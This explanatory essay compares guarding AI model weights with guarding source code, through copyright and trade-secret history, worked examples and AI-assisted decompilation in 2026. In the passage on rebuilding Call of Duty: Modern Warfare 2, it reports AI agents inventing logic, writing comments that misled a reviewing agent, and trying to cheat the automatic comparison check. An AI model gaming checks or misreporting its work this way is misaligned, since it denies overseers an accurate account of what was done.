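# Protecting AI model weights by secrecy, and the comparison with guarding source code

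## Source code, compiled programs and model weights

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. A developer produces them through a long computation called training and stores them in one or more files, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on defending such files, a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars' worth of computing to produce. A competitor who obtains the weights can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.

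The law may not stop that competitor. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover weights, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent either way. A developer might try to protect a weight file by never releasing it. The obvious comparison is with software firms, many of which sell compiled programs that computers can run but keep the human-readable source code secret. How far the comparison helps depends on what each kind of file contains.

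### Source code and the compiled program

A program begins as source code, which is text that a programmer writes in a language such as C or Java. Suppose a courier firm wants to estimate how long each delivery will take. Its programmer might write this line:

`minutes = 3 * km + 2 * stops + 5;  // five minutes to park`

The line multiplies the distance by three and the number of stops by two, then adds five. The names show what each quantity is. The note after the two slashes gives human readers the reason for the five, and the computer ignores it. If parking became harder, a different programmer could open the file a year later and change the 5 to an 8.

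A processor cannot execute that text directly. A separate program, the compiler, first translates it into object code. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, explains that object code consists of zeros and ones that a computer can execute. The result is the compiled program, also called a binary. Compiling keeps the arithmetic, because the machine has to perform it, but removes the note about parking and usually the names `km` and `stops`.

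*Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (Fromer, 2019), a study of trade secrecy and computing, points out that even expert programmers find object code hard to read. They can still work backwards from it to an approximation of the source. This is called reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how somebody made it. In the courier's case this would be easy, because the object code still contains the 3, the 2 and the 5. With a program of a million lines, it can take skilled people a long time.

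### Training and the weight file

The courier firm could get its estimate another way. It could keep the shape of the formula and let records of past deliveries fix the numbers:

minutes = a × km + b × stops + c

This is a model with two inputs and three weights, a, b and c. Training starts from arbitrary values, say 1, 1 and 0. The first record in the firm's log is a trip of 4 kilometres with 2 stops that took 21 minutes. The untrained model gives 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 minutes, which is 15 too few. The training program adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.01, a rises by 0.01 × 15 × 4 = 0.6 and b by 0.01 × 15 × 2 = 0.3. The weight c doesn't multiply an input, so it rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The new weights (1.6, 1.3 and 0.15) give 9.15 minutes for the same trip, which is closer but still badly wrong. After many passes through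 thousands of records the weights settle, perhaps at 3.1, 1.9 and 5.2, and the model estimates 21.4 minutes for that trip.

Large models are trained in broadly the same way as small ones. The main difference is scale, since a large language model has billions of weights. Henderson and Lemley describe training as a process that starts from random weights and modifies them over time until the model predicts better. Developers choose the data and the method, and can steer the model's general behaviour, but they do not pick the individual weights.

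What does the finished file look like? One common format, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes, consists of a short header and then raw numbers, with nothing in it that a computer could execute. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the format's technical reference, gives the exact layout. The first eight bytes state the length of the header. The header lists each block of numbers by name, with its number type, its dimensions and its position in the file. The numbers follow. For the courier's model, the header could be this:

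`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}`

A list named "w" holds three 32-bit numbers (3.1, 1.9 and 5.2) in the next twelve bytes. The whole file is 75 bytes: eight for the length, 55 for the header and twelve for the weights.

Someone who opens the file learns very little. It does not mention kilometres, stops or minutes, and it does not contain the formula, the delivery log or the step size. It also has no counterpart to the programmer's note about parking. The 5.2 might reflect parking, slow lifts or a queue at the depot gate, and the training program never separated them. Many different logs could have produced the same three numbers. But a rival who copies the 75 bytes, and knows or guesses the formula, can use the weights without understanding them and get the same 21.4 minutes for that trip as the firm does.

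A reader who knew what the inputs were could work out a good deal from only three weights, for instance that each kilometre adds about three minutes. They could learn much less from the weights of a large model. Each layer passes its results to the next, so a single weight rarely corresponds to anything people have a word for. Researchers can trace and even edit some behaviours, but Henderson and Lemley note that training produces most of them automatically.

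The labels in a real weight file hardly help explain what the numbers do. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows a header entry from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The entry is named `h.10.ln_1.weight` and covers 768 numbers. An engineer who knows the design can tell that these numbers belong to a rescaling step in one of the model's repeated blocks, but cannot tell from the entry or the numbers what they contribute to the model's command of English.

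The weights file cannot run by itself, so a model also needs inference software, the program that loads the weights and does the calculations. This program can be very small. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* presents a working one for GPT-2 that takes up roughly 3,000 bytes, including the part that reads the weights from disk. The header entry above points to numbers that end more than 223 million bytes into GPT-2's weight data, so the weights take up at least 70,000 times as much room as the program. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* similarly describes models in general as a simple run file and a much larger file of parameters (weights). According to Henderson and Lemley, anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the inference software without much trouble, although very small differences sometimes decide whether the model works properly. A developer therefore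 has more reason to guard the weights than the inference software.

### What else there is to keep or release

Developers produce weights using training code and training data, and can keep each of these secret or publish it separately. Training code is the program that adjusted the weights, and it is source code in the ordinary sense because people wrote it. Training data is the material the program processed, such as the courier's delivery log or, for a language model, text from websites, books and other digital sources. Preparing the data can take a lot of human effort and judgment, as Henderson and Lemley observe, and none of that work is visible in the weight file.

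Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. Say a rival in a hillier city has copied the courier's 75 bytes, and its own 4-kilometre trip with 2 stops took 26 minutes. One adjustment with the same step size moves the estimate from 21.4 minutes to about 22.4, and more records would close the gap. The rival needs its own data and a training program, but not the original log or the original training program.

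A developer can sell access to a model without handing over the file by hosting it. The model stays on the developer's computers, or on those of a partner cloud company, and customers send requests and receive answers through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Fromer writes that users of hosted software in general can observe little beyond the interface, their own input and the output. Unlike the customer for an ordinary compiled program, who has a copy to take apart, a customer with hosted access has only the model's answers, though these can be revealing too.

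Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, normally under a licence. This is usually called open weights. The licences typically let people download, run and modify the model, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley. Some also limit commercial use or forbid using the model to build a competitor.

Releasing a model's weights reveals less than releasing a program's source code, though the two are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta released the weights and inference code under restrictive licence terms but kept the training code private. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, also came with data and training code, though still with some restrictions on use. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) says that source code used to give researchers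 the complete blueprint to check, whereas open weights give them only the finished product. A developer can therefore release the weights and still keep secrets, including the data and methods that would help somebody build the next model.

### Secrecy in fact and legal protection

Four branches of law are relevant here. Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something, such as the text of a program, but not the underlying ideas, procedures or mathematics. A patent lets an inventor who publishes an invention stop others from making, using or selling it until twenty years after filing, even if they thought of it independently. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others lack it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection applies only against people who obtain, use or disclose the information wrongfully, for example through theft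 or a breach of confidence. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

Each of these gives a developer a legal claim, but none stops anyone from copying a file off a machine. Actual secrecy means that other people do not have the information, whether or not the law would punish them for taking it. *Secrecy is Dead* (Bambauer 2016) makes this distinction, arguing that inventors choose between disclosure and secrecy and that trade secret law is only one means of protecting a secret. Owners normally turn to it when encryption, confidentiality agreements and other precautions have failed or are about to fail, since there is nobody to sue while the precautions work.

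A developer can have legal protection without practical protection, or the reverse. If the courier has no legal right in its three weights but keeps them on a computer that no outsider can reach, its rival still cannot run the model. If the courier has an excellent legal claim but a departing employee posts the file online, the courier may win damages from the employee, and a judge may order particular people to stop using the weights, but the 75 bytes will still be on other people's computers. Secrecy can also end without any wrongdoing because, as Fromer explains, trade secret law deliberately leaves people free to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering.

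Technical locks make a file harder to take and also help to show a court that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on an intellectual property law blog, observes that courts give great weight to attempts to keep information "factually secret", such as compiling code or requiring passwords, and also give weight to contractual terms that restrict what users may do. The post favours trade secrecy over patents for weights and several other parts of an AI system, mainly because they are so easy to keep secret.

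How easy it is to keep such secrets is open to argument. Bambauer expected actual secrecy to become steadily less reliable, forcing firms to rely more on the law, because networked computers can be broken into, employees carry cameras and file-transfer programs, and copying costs next to nothing. Fromer, writing three years later, saw secrecy in software growing stronger. When a program runs in the cloud, customers no longer receive object code they could reverse engineer, and a firm can keep a machine-learning model and its training data in-house indefinitely. Fromer regards this as a problem for competition because it prevents reverse engineering that the law was meant to allow.

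The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Fromer is thinking mainly of customers and competitors who study a product they obtained lawfully, while Bambauer is thinking of intruders and careless or disloyal staff. Hosted access protects well against curious customers, who never touch the weight file, but much less well against intruders, because the weights must still be on the machines that run the model. *CloakLM* points out that serving customers at scale spreads the weights across rented processors and shared data centres, where the same file stays in use, unchanged, through millions of requests.

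## How software firms sold programs and kept the source code secret

Before hosting became common, a software firm could hardly earn money from a program without giving its customers copies. The tapes, disks and chips it shipped contained the program that competitors wanted. Many firms therefore supplied only the compiled version, which ran on the customer's computer but was hard for a programmer to understand or change.

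### What compiling leaves out

Suppose the courier firm's programmer rewrites the delivery estimate as three functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result:

```
// Rates from the spring depot survey
static int driving(int km)      { return 3 * km; }
static int unloading(int stops) { return 2 * stops; }

int delivery_minutes(int km, int stops)
{
    return driving(km) + unloading(stops) + 5;  // five minutes to park
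}
```

A compiler that aims for speed on an ordinary PC processor can reduce this to three machine instructions. In assembly language, a notation that gives each instruction a short label, they look like this:

```
lea eax, [rdi + rdi*2]
lea eax, [rax + rsi*2 + 5]
ret
```

The processor holds the distance in a storage slot called `rdi` and the number of stops in another called `rsi`. The first instruction adds the distance to twice itself, the second adds twice the number of stops plus five, and the third returns the result. A trip of 4 kilometres with 2 stops gives 21 minutes, as it would in the source code. The three instructions take up eight bytes in the compiled program, which programmers usually write as `8D 04 7F 8D 44 70 05 C3`.

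The compiler has discarded the comments, most of the names, and the structure. The programmer kept the driving and unloading calculations separate so that a colleague could revise one without touching the other, but the compiler merged them into the main calculation because that saves two jumps. The name `delivery_minutes` may remain if other programs need it to call the function. Otherwise, the seller can delete it before shipping.

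A decompiler works in the other direction, from machine instructions to something like source code. Given the eight bytes, it might produce this:

```
int sub_1130(int a1, int a2)
{
    return 3 * a1 + 2 * a2 + 5;
}
```

The arithmetic is right, but `sub_1130` only records where in the file the function sits, `a1` and `a2` just mean the first and second inputs, and nothing connects the 5 with parking. The output is much worse for longer functions. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis describes a stretch of decompiled code from Nintendo 64 games that is actually a single command to load an image into the graphics hardware. Only someone who already knows that console's graphics commands would recognise it.

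The buyer of the courier's program can run it without any of this knowledge, but changing it is harder. If parking now takes eight minutes, a buyer who knew where to look could change the seventh byte from 05 to 08. In a program of several million bytes, though, the value 5 appears thousands of times, and some of those may stand for the working days in a week or the lines on a form. Adding a feature, such as an allowance for stairs, is harder still. A programmer with the source code adds one line and compiles again. Without it, the buyer would have to add instructions that don't fit in the eight bytes, move the code that follows, and correct every instruction that refers to the moved code. The seller's next release would then overwrite the buyer's work.

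### Confidential licences and doubtful copyright

For years, American software firms could not be sure that copyright covered the compiled programs they shipped. In 1908 the Supreme Court had held that a piano roll was not a copy of the song it played, because people could not read the music from the holes. Compiled programs seemed similar, since people could not easily read them either. Congress rewrote the copyright statute in 1976 and added a definition of "computer program" in 1980, but in July 1982 a federal trial judge still doubted whether Apple could claim copyright in compiled code.

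Confidential licences let firms avoid the doubt. AT&T, the telephone company whose Bell Laboratories wrote the Unix operating system, supplied Unix source code to universities, government agencies and companies that agreed to limits on passing it on. Judge Debevoise (1993) wrote in *Unix System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc* that the University of California at Berkeley first made such an agreement in 1973. The price of a licence later rose to around $200,000. From 1984 AT&T also distributed the compiled form of one version, 32V, with no restriction on redistributing that form. According to Debevoise, the company relied on people generally being unable to read long strings of zeros and ones.

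IBM also began to withhold source code. Customers of its mainframes, the large computers that ran banks and government departments, were used to getting source code with most of the software. On February 8, 1983, IBM (1983) told them in an announcement letter that it would ship selected new programs, and selected new versions of existing ones, "in object code only". IBM would review each program separately, so some would still come with source code. Where it withheld the source, it promised better guides for diagnosing faults and, if customers needed to extend the program, "user exits", which are points where the program runs the customer's own code. In the same letter, IBM banned customers from decompiling any of its licensed programs. Its stated reason was to protect its programming investment and technology.

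Customers objected when they heard the news at a 1983 meeting of SHARE, the association of large IBM users. *IBM policies on distribution of "source"*, an attendee's recollection, describes a hostile audience passing round protest buttons. *Session S987*, a set of notes from a 1988 SHARE meeting, attributes two motives to IBM: protecting its trade secrets and stopping customers' programmers from modifying its code. The second motive concerned customers rather than rivals, and withholding the source also made existing customers more dependent on IBM for repairs and new features.

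Six months after IBM's letter, an appeals court removed most of the doubt about copyright. Franklin Computer had copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs to build a machine that could run software written for the Apple II. The copying was easy to prove because an Apple programmer had embedded his name in one of the programs, and the name appeared on Franklin's disk. Apple estimated that the programs took 46 person-months to develop and cost more than $740,000. Franklin admitted copying them but argued that nobody could hold copyright in such programs.

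Judge Sloviter (1983), in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*, rejected the argument that a work must be readable by people to be protected by copyright. The 1976 statute covers works that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine or device", and the 1980 definition covers instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly". A processor can directly use only compiled code, so the definition had to include it. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, who had refused Apple a temporary order against Franklin. Nussbaum (1984), in *Software Protection*, wrote that the decision helped stabilise copyright law for software.

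Firms kept their source code secret even after copyright became more certain. AT&T started distributing compiled copies of 32V the following year, and IBM went on withdrawing source code through the 1980s. Copyright stopped a firm like Franklin from duplicating a disk, but it did not stop a competitor from reading a program, learning how it worked and writing another one. Hiding the source code slowed that learning, so it remained useful even to firms whose copyright was secure.

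### What Unix and RC4 lost

AT&T's reliance on licences became a problem for it in 1993. Programmers at Berkeley had spent years adding to Unix, and then released Net2, a version from which they had tried to remove all of AT&T's code. A start-up, Berkeley Software Design (BSDi), built a commercial product on it. Unix System Laboratories (USL), the AT&T subsidiary that then owned Unix, sued for copyright infringement and theft of trade secrets.

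USL's expert spent more than 400 hours comparing the programs. Outside comments and files of shared definitions, 56 of about 231,000 lines overlapped in the core of the system, and 130 of 1.3 million elsewhere. Debevoise refused USL's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped BSDi from distributing the code until trial.

The copyright claim was weak because AT&T had sent the 32V source code to thousands of licensees without a copyright notice. For a work of that date, publishing without a notice could forfeit the copyright, and USL did not fit any of the exceptions. USL also claimed trade secrets, but the names of files and functions could not be secret because anyone could print them from the compiled copies. Comments were harder to get, but Judge Debevoise thought they gave BSDi no competitive advantage. The instructions themselves and the way AT&T had organised them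 might still have been partly secret. Debevoise accepted that an owner can share a secret with many licensees and keep it legally secret as long as the owner controls who gets it. But after a generation of programmers had studied and imitated Unix, he could not tell which parts were still secret.

According to *USL Again Fails to Halt BSDI Shipments*, the court confirmed the refusal on March 30. It never gave a final ruling on which parts of Unix were secret, because the parties settled in 1994. The settlement required that only three of the 18,000 files in the Berkeley distribution be removed and that another 70 carry USL's copyright notice.

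In the 1993 ruling, Debevoise saw an enormous difference between a programmer who writes an operating system with the help of textbooks and scattered pieces of code and one who downloads the whole system. The first may spend a long time writing and testing without success, while the second has a working system at once. A product can therefore keep much of its value even after knowledge about how it works is published.

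RC4, a cipher for scrambling messages, was a different kind of secret because anyone who knew how it worked could write a program that did the same thing. The cryptographer Ron Rivest designed it in 1987 for the company RSA Data Security, which neither patented nor published it. Other firms licensed it and built it into their products. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted source code for the cipher to a mailing list called Cypherpunks, and copies soon reached a public newsgroup. People who had licensed software found that its output matched that of the posted code.

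The RC4 procedure fits into about a dozen lines of code. It starts with a list of the numbers from 0 to 255 and uses the secret key to shuffle them. It then repeatedly swaps two entries and reads out a third to get the next byte for scrambling the message. A programmer who has seen the procedure once can write a new version from memory. RSA's copyright in its own code did not prevent this, because copyright does not cover a procedure. RSA still held the trademark, so other people's versions usually went by names such as ARCFOUR or "alleged RC4".

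The public never learned whether the poster had broken a promise of confidentiality or had taken a licensed product apart. RSA might have had a claim in the first case if it could have found the person, but damages would not have made the cipher secret again. Cryptographers could now examine it, and over the next two decades they found enough weaknesses that in 2015 the internet's standards body banned it from the protocol that secures web traffic.

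### The buyer's right to look inside

If the poster had worked from a product bought in a shop, American trade secret law would probably have allowed it. The Supreme Court explained why in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). A division of Kewanee had learned to grow very large crystals for detecting radiation and kept the process secret. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left for a new competitor, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within about nine months. Bicron argued that federal patent law barred states from protecting inventions as secrets.

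The Court disagreed, in part because trade secret law gives much less protection than a patent. Trade secret law allows others to discover an invention independently or reverse engineer it, and an inventor who wants to prevent that has to apply for a patent and publish the invention. If state law had offered the same protection without publication, fewer inventors would have had a reason to disclose their inventions. The former employees had not reverse engineered anything, and Kewanee won.

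Software raised an extra difficulty, because taking a program apart involves copying it. In *Sega Enterprises v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade wanted to sell cartridges for Sega's Genesis console without paying for a licence. It bought a console and some of Sega's games, translated the compiled code into readable form and studied the printouts to learn what a cartridge needed to work on the console. Its engineers described those requirements in a manual that contained none of Sega's code, and other programmers used the manual to write Accolade's games.

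Accolade had copied Sega's code in the process, and Sega sued for copyright infringement. The appeals court held that this was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It said the defence applies when copying is the only way to reach the unprotected ideas in a program and the person has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Otherwise a firm could get a monopoly over how its program works just by shipping it in a form that people cannot read, instead of meeting the stricter conditions of patent law.

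Sellers can try to take this freedom away by contract, as IBM did in 1983. In the United States, a federal appeals court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Since 1991, European Union law has instead given lawful users a right to decompile a program when that is necessary to make another program work with it, and a contract cannot remove that right. American law also restricts breaking the technical locks on a product, with an exception for making programs work together.

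Even with these limits, the law gave software firms little protection against a buyer willing to spend time working out how a program worked. Firms could accept this because a competitor who needed two years to understand a program would be working from a version the seller had long since replaced.

### Would weaker copyright open the source code?

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, saw that this arrangement created a problem for people who wanted to weaken copyright. The movement defines free software as software that users may run, study, change and share. Many of its authors use the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone distribute modified versions if they pass on the source code under the same terms. Authors can enforce this condition only because they hold copyright.

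Sweden's Pirate Party proposed to cut copyright for commercial use to five years. In *How the Swedish Pirate Party Platform Backfires on Free Software*, Stallman supported shorter copyright in general but objected that this plan would favour proprietary software. After five years the source code of a GPL program would enter the public domain, and any company could use it in a closed product. The company could keep its own source code secret, because the end of copyright would not oblige it to publish the code. Users could copy the compiled program but could not readily change it. A licence agreement might forbid copying too, and a seller could build in a "time bomb" that stopped the program after five years.

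Stallman proposed requiring any firm that released a compiled program to put the source code in escrow with a third party, who would publish it when the copyright expired. In *Comments on Roderick Long's Article*, he calls the choice of legal mechanism "just an implementation detail" because what matters to him is whether users have freedom, which hidden source code can deny them as effectively as copyright can.

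The history supports much of this. The copyright in Unix was doubtful, but Berkeley still felt obliged to remove AT&T's code because its licence required it. RSA had no exclusive right to the RC4 algorithm, but kept it secret for seven years.

Defenders of shorter copyright had some answers. In 2010, txwikinger pointed out on a Canadian mailing list for Ubuntu users that only old releases would lose protection, while free programs that people keep improving would always have recent parts under copyright. That makes the loss to free software smaller, but txwikinger conceded that closed programs benefit in the same way, and their source code would still be hidden. Falkvinge (2012), in *Stallman Endorses Pirate Party Position on Trademarks, Patent and Copyright Monopolies*, came closer to a compromise. The party, which Falkvinge had founded, by then favoured letting owners extend the five years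 to twenty by registering a work, and the state could demand the source code in return. But a firm that cared more about secrecy could decline to register and still have five years of copyright, and few programs are worth much in their original form after that.

A better reply is that copyright also restricts what people can do with a decompiled program. Someone who decompiles a program today may be allowed to learn from it, as Accolade did, but usually can't publish the reconstructed code or distribute an altered copy. Expiry would lift that ban for everybody, so volunteers could rebuild the source, remove the time bomb and share the result. A licence agreement would generally bind only those who had accepted it. The original source code would still be secret, but the secrecy would protect the seller only as long as rebuilding the code took more work than anyone was willing to do. When Stallman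 wrote the essay, rebuilding most large programs took so much work that the objection was valid for them.

### Cheap decompilation

Recovering source code from compiled programs became much easier in 2026. The clearest record comes from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. In the strictest form of this work, called matching decompilation, they write source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. The site decomp.dev had tracked their progress since 2024, with a page for each game showing the percentage completed. In October 2026 its founder, Luke Street, announced the closure of the public index and leaderboard.

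Koebler (2026) reported the shutdown for the site 404 Media in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It Too Easy*. Street's own explanation had more to do with how people behaved. As quoted in GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, Street accepted that AI, with guidance and review, significantly speeds up the work, but complained that outsiders copied other teams' unfinished projects to complete them with AI, or rushed out barely working versions of games.

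Street's statement also shows that the change is recent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, matching a game often took years. Models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already seemed able to use the hobbyists' tools, but people had to clean up much of their output, and they cost too much for what they delivered. Later models, including GPT-6 Astra, work on a task for longer, write more natural code and cost less to run.

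This kind of work suits AI unusually well. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* describes how an AI agent writes source code, compiles it and compares the result with the original, byte for byte. If the bytes differ, the agent tries again. A wrong guess wastes some computing time but does no other harm.

In the largest published example, Maurice Heumann used AI agents to rebuild *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a 2009 shooter, and at first had no such check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the first month's code was easy to read but wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts, and their comments defending the changes misled another agent assigned to review them. Heumann's team eventually deleted all the comments and added an automatic comparison with the original program,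 which the agents at first tried to cheat. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 through flat-rate subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 at pay-per-use developer prices.

Another project took less than a week. *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, a report on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, describes how Aditya Singh's agents produced more than 523,000 lines of source code that compile to an exact copy of a 2004 test version of *Resident Evil 4*. It helped that the developers had left behind a file listing the original function names, which sellers normally remove. From the rebuilt code, players learned the exact formula by which the game secretly adjusts its difficulty, which they had been trying to work out for some twenty years.

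Matching the bytes does not recover everything the compiler discarded. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis calls matching only the first step, because somebody still has to work out what each function is for and name it sensibly. In the courier's program, a perfect match would recover the 5, and an AI model might guess from nearby code that it had to do with parking, but nobody could recover the depot survey by studying the code.

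The same methods can be used on commercial programs that have no hobbyist following. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) covers an experiment by the security firm Intezer, whose agents rebuilt the workplace chat program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a piece of malware. The rebuilt malware came to about 3,100 lines, and a comparison tool rated its compiled form 92.8% similar to the original. The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the researchers to add an autocomplete feature, a change that a buyer of compiled software could not easily have made before. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, and Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost.

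A competitor may not need a program's source code if it can imitate what the program does. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas and a small team released free substitutes for Photoshop and other Adobe programs under the name ArtCraft. According to Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*, the team used Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse engineer Adobe's programs and then wrote new ones from what it had learned. Engadget's reviewer could do most everyday editing immediately because the menus were nearly identical, but users reported that the program deleted images and merged layers at random. The reviewer could not open Photoshop files, though the Swiss site Watson reported in *Photoshop und Co. mit KI geklont* that it opened them without trouble. Within days Thomas added versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

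These clones are rougher than the rebuilt games, probably partly because there is no automatic way to check them. An agent can compare two files byte for byte, but no simple test shows that a new program behaves like Photoshop in every situation. Legally, source code that compiles into an exact copy of a game is hard to present as independent work, whereas a clone written from scratch may take only functions, which copyright does not protect. HotHardware's *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* still warns that Adobe and Microsoft could sue, because the substitutes closely follow the originals' appearance and features.

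Software firms used to rely on buyers being unable to afford everything they were allowed to do with a program. AI has narrowed that gap, which weakens Stallman's objection to shorter copyright, at least for programs that customers can download. If copyright on those programs ended tomorrow, volunteers could rebuild many of them in weeks or months. Firms that still want to ship compiled programs can scramble the code before release, as Intezer advises, although its researchers say only that this makes the code harder for AI agents to analyze.

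Software firms can also rely on copyright when secrecy fails. When *Grand Theft Auto 6* came out for consoles in November 2026, programmers began using AI within days to produce unofficial PC versions. The publisher, Take-Two, used copyright notices to get more than 3,000 code repositories removed from GitHub, according to the law firm Rouse's *AI-Driven Decompilation Risk Triggers GTA Style Criminal Race For GTA 6!* (2026). No complete, playable PC version had appeared by December 1. Take-Two could send the notices because games are clearly protected by copyright, but the developer of an AI model may have no comparable claim over its weights.

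A firm's remaining option is to ship less of its program. Much of Slack runs on the company's own servers, so Intezer's agents had no copy of that part to examine. They watched the traffic between the real program and the server, read Slack's documentation and wrote a compatible server. Their version of Slack could run on that server, but they never obtained Slack's server code.

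## Whether weights are more like source code or a compiled program

Programmers can read and change source code easily, and a compiled program only with difficulty. Weights are like a compiled program in that nobody can read them, but like source code in that anyone with suitable hardware and some examples can change what the model does by training them further. People therefore disagree about which comparison fits, depending on whether they care more about reading or changing.

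### Made by a machine and unreadable

Weights resemble a compiled program in how developers produce them. *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet* (Pappacoda, 2025) compares the two processes for Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble. Developers build a program using source code and a compiler, and a model using training data and a neural network (the structure whose weights training adjusts). In both cases, people prepare the input and a machine produces the output.

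The parallel is loose, though. A compiler translates source code, so a patient engineer can trace each of the eight bytes in the courier's program back to something the programmer wrote. In training, every record in the delivery log moved all three weights a little, so no part of the result corresponds to a single record. The costs also differ. A software firm spends nearly all its money on writing source code and very little on compiling it. Training a large model is itself a major expense, so someone who stole only the training code and data would still have to pay for the training run.

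Weights are in one way even harder to read than compiled code. A decompiler can recover a program's formulas because the compiler keeps the arithmetic, but no tool turns the weights of a large model into rules a programmer might have written. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, said that a weight file looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it".

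An argument in American constitutional law relies on the same fact. The First Amendment protects speech against government restriction, and courts have sometimes treated source code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but it did not extend the protection to object code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that weights belong with object code because weights instruct a machine and engineers do not discuss a model parameter by parameter. Training and inference code would probably still count as speech, since people write and discuss it.

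Mark and Scher were looking for ways to restrict dangerous models that would survive a court challenge, such as requiring government approval before release. The precedent supports their argument only weakly because, as they acknowledge, it does not bind other courts. The court also left object code out of its ruling, which is different from deciding that object code can never be speech. Their argument is about whether people communicate through weights, while a developer worried about competitors needs to know how easily someone else could improve the weights.

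### Changing a model through its weights

The *GNU General Public License v3* defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as any other form. The license requires distributors to pass on the source code, so its definition has to exclude a version from which a firm has stripped every name and comment. The definition does not mention readability, or whether a person or a machine produced the file.

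Weights do fairly well on this test. To allow for stairs, a buyer of the courier's compiled program had to fit in new instructions and then correct others. A rival with the three weights has an easier job. It adds a fourth weight, d, for flights of stairs and sets it to 0, which leaves the estimates unchanged. Then it continues training on its own records, without having to find out why c was 5.2. Suppose a trip of 4 kilometres with 2 stops and 3 flights of stairs took 27 minutes. The model's estimate is 21.4, which is 5.6 too low. With the earlier step size of 0.01, d rises by 0.01 × 5.6 × 3 = 0.168, the other weights also rise a little, and the new estimate is 23.1 minutes. More records would bring it closer.

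Engineers generally adapt large models by collecting examples of the behaviour they want and fine-tuning on those, rather than editing individual weights by hand. This takes some skill. In a survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 18% of 1,411 developers named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising models as a challenge, compared with 27% who named the cost of computing. Some of those who didn't mention fine-tuning or customising may never have tried it.

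Fine-tuning has limits that editing source code does not. Suppose one of the courier's drivers often forgot to log the end of a trip until after lunch, and those records pushed c too high. The courier can delete the records and retrain, but the rival cannot tell that anything went wrong and can only fine-tune on better records and hope the error fades. Anyone fine-tuning a model faces the same problem if its developer deliberately trained it to praise the developer's products. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) makes the general point that people who receive only weights inherit the original developer's decisions as defaults.

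So the preferred form depends on the model and on the change. The courier has no reason to fine-tune three weights, because correcting the log and retraining takes a second. For a model that cost millions to train, retraining from the data for every adjustment would make no sense. But a developer who wants a different mix of languages, or a larger model, still needs the data and the training code.

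### The dispute over open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, adopted its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 to set out what a developer must publish before calling a model open. The definition borrows the idea of a preferred form but does not treat any single file as that form. A developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not always have to release the data itself. The same rules apply to someone who publishes only a weight file, so under this definition weights are one part of the source.

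In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI rejects the view that training data are a model's source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use the data when they modify a trained model. Programmers can read the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and reliably rebuild the compiled version from it, but even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. The law can also prevent developers from sharing training data. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a law that allows training on copyrighted text may not allow the developer to share that text. When volunteers tested existing models against the OSI's definition, OLMo, Pythia and three others passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

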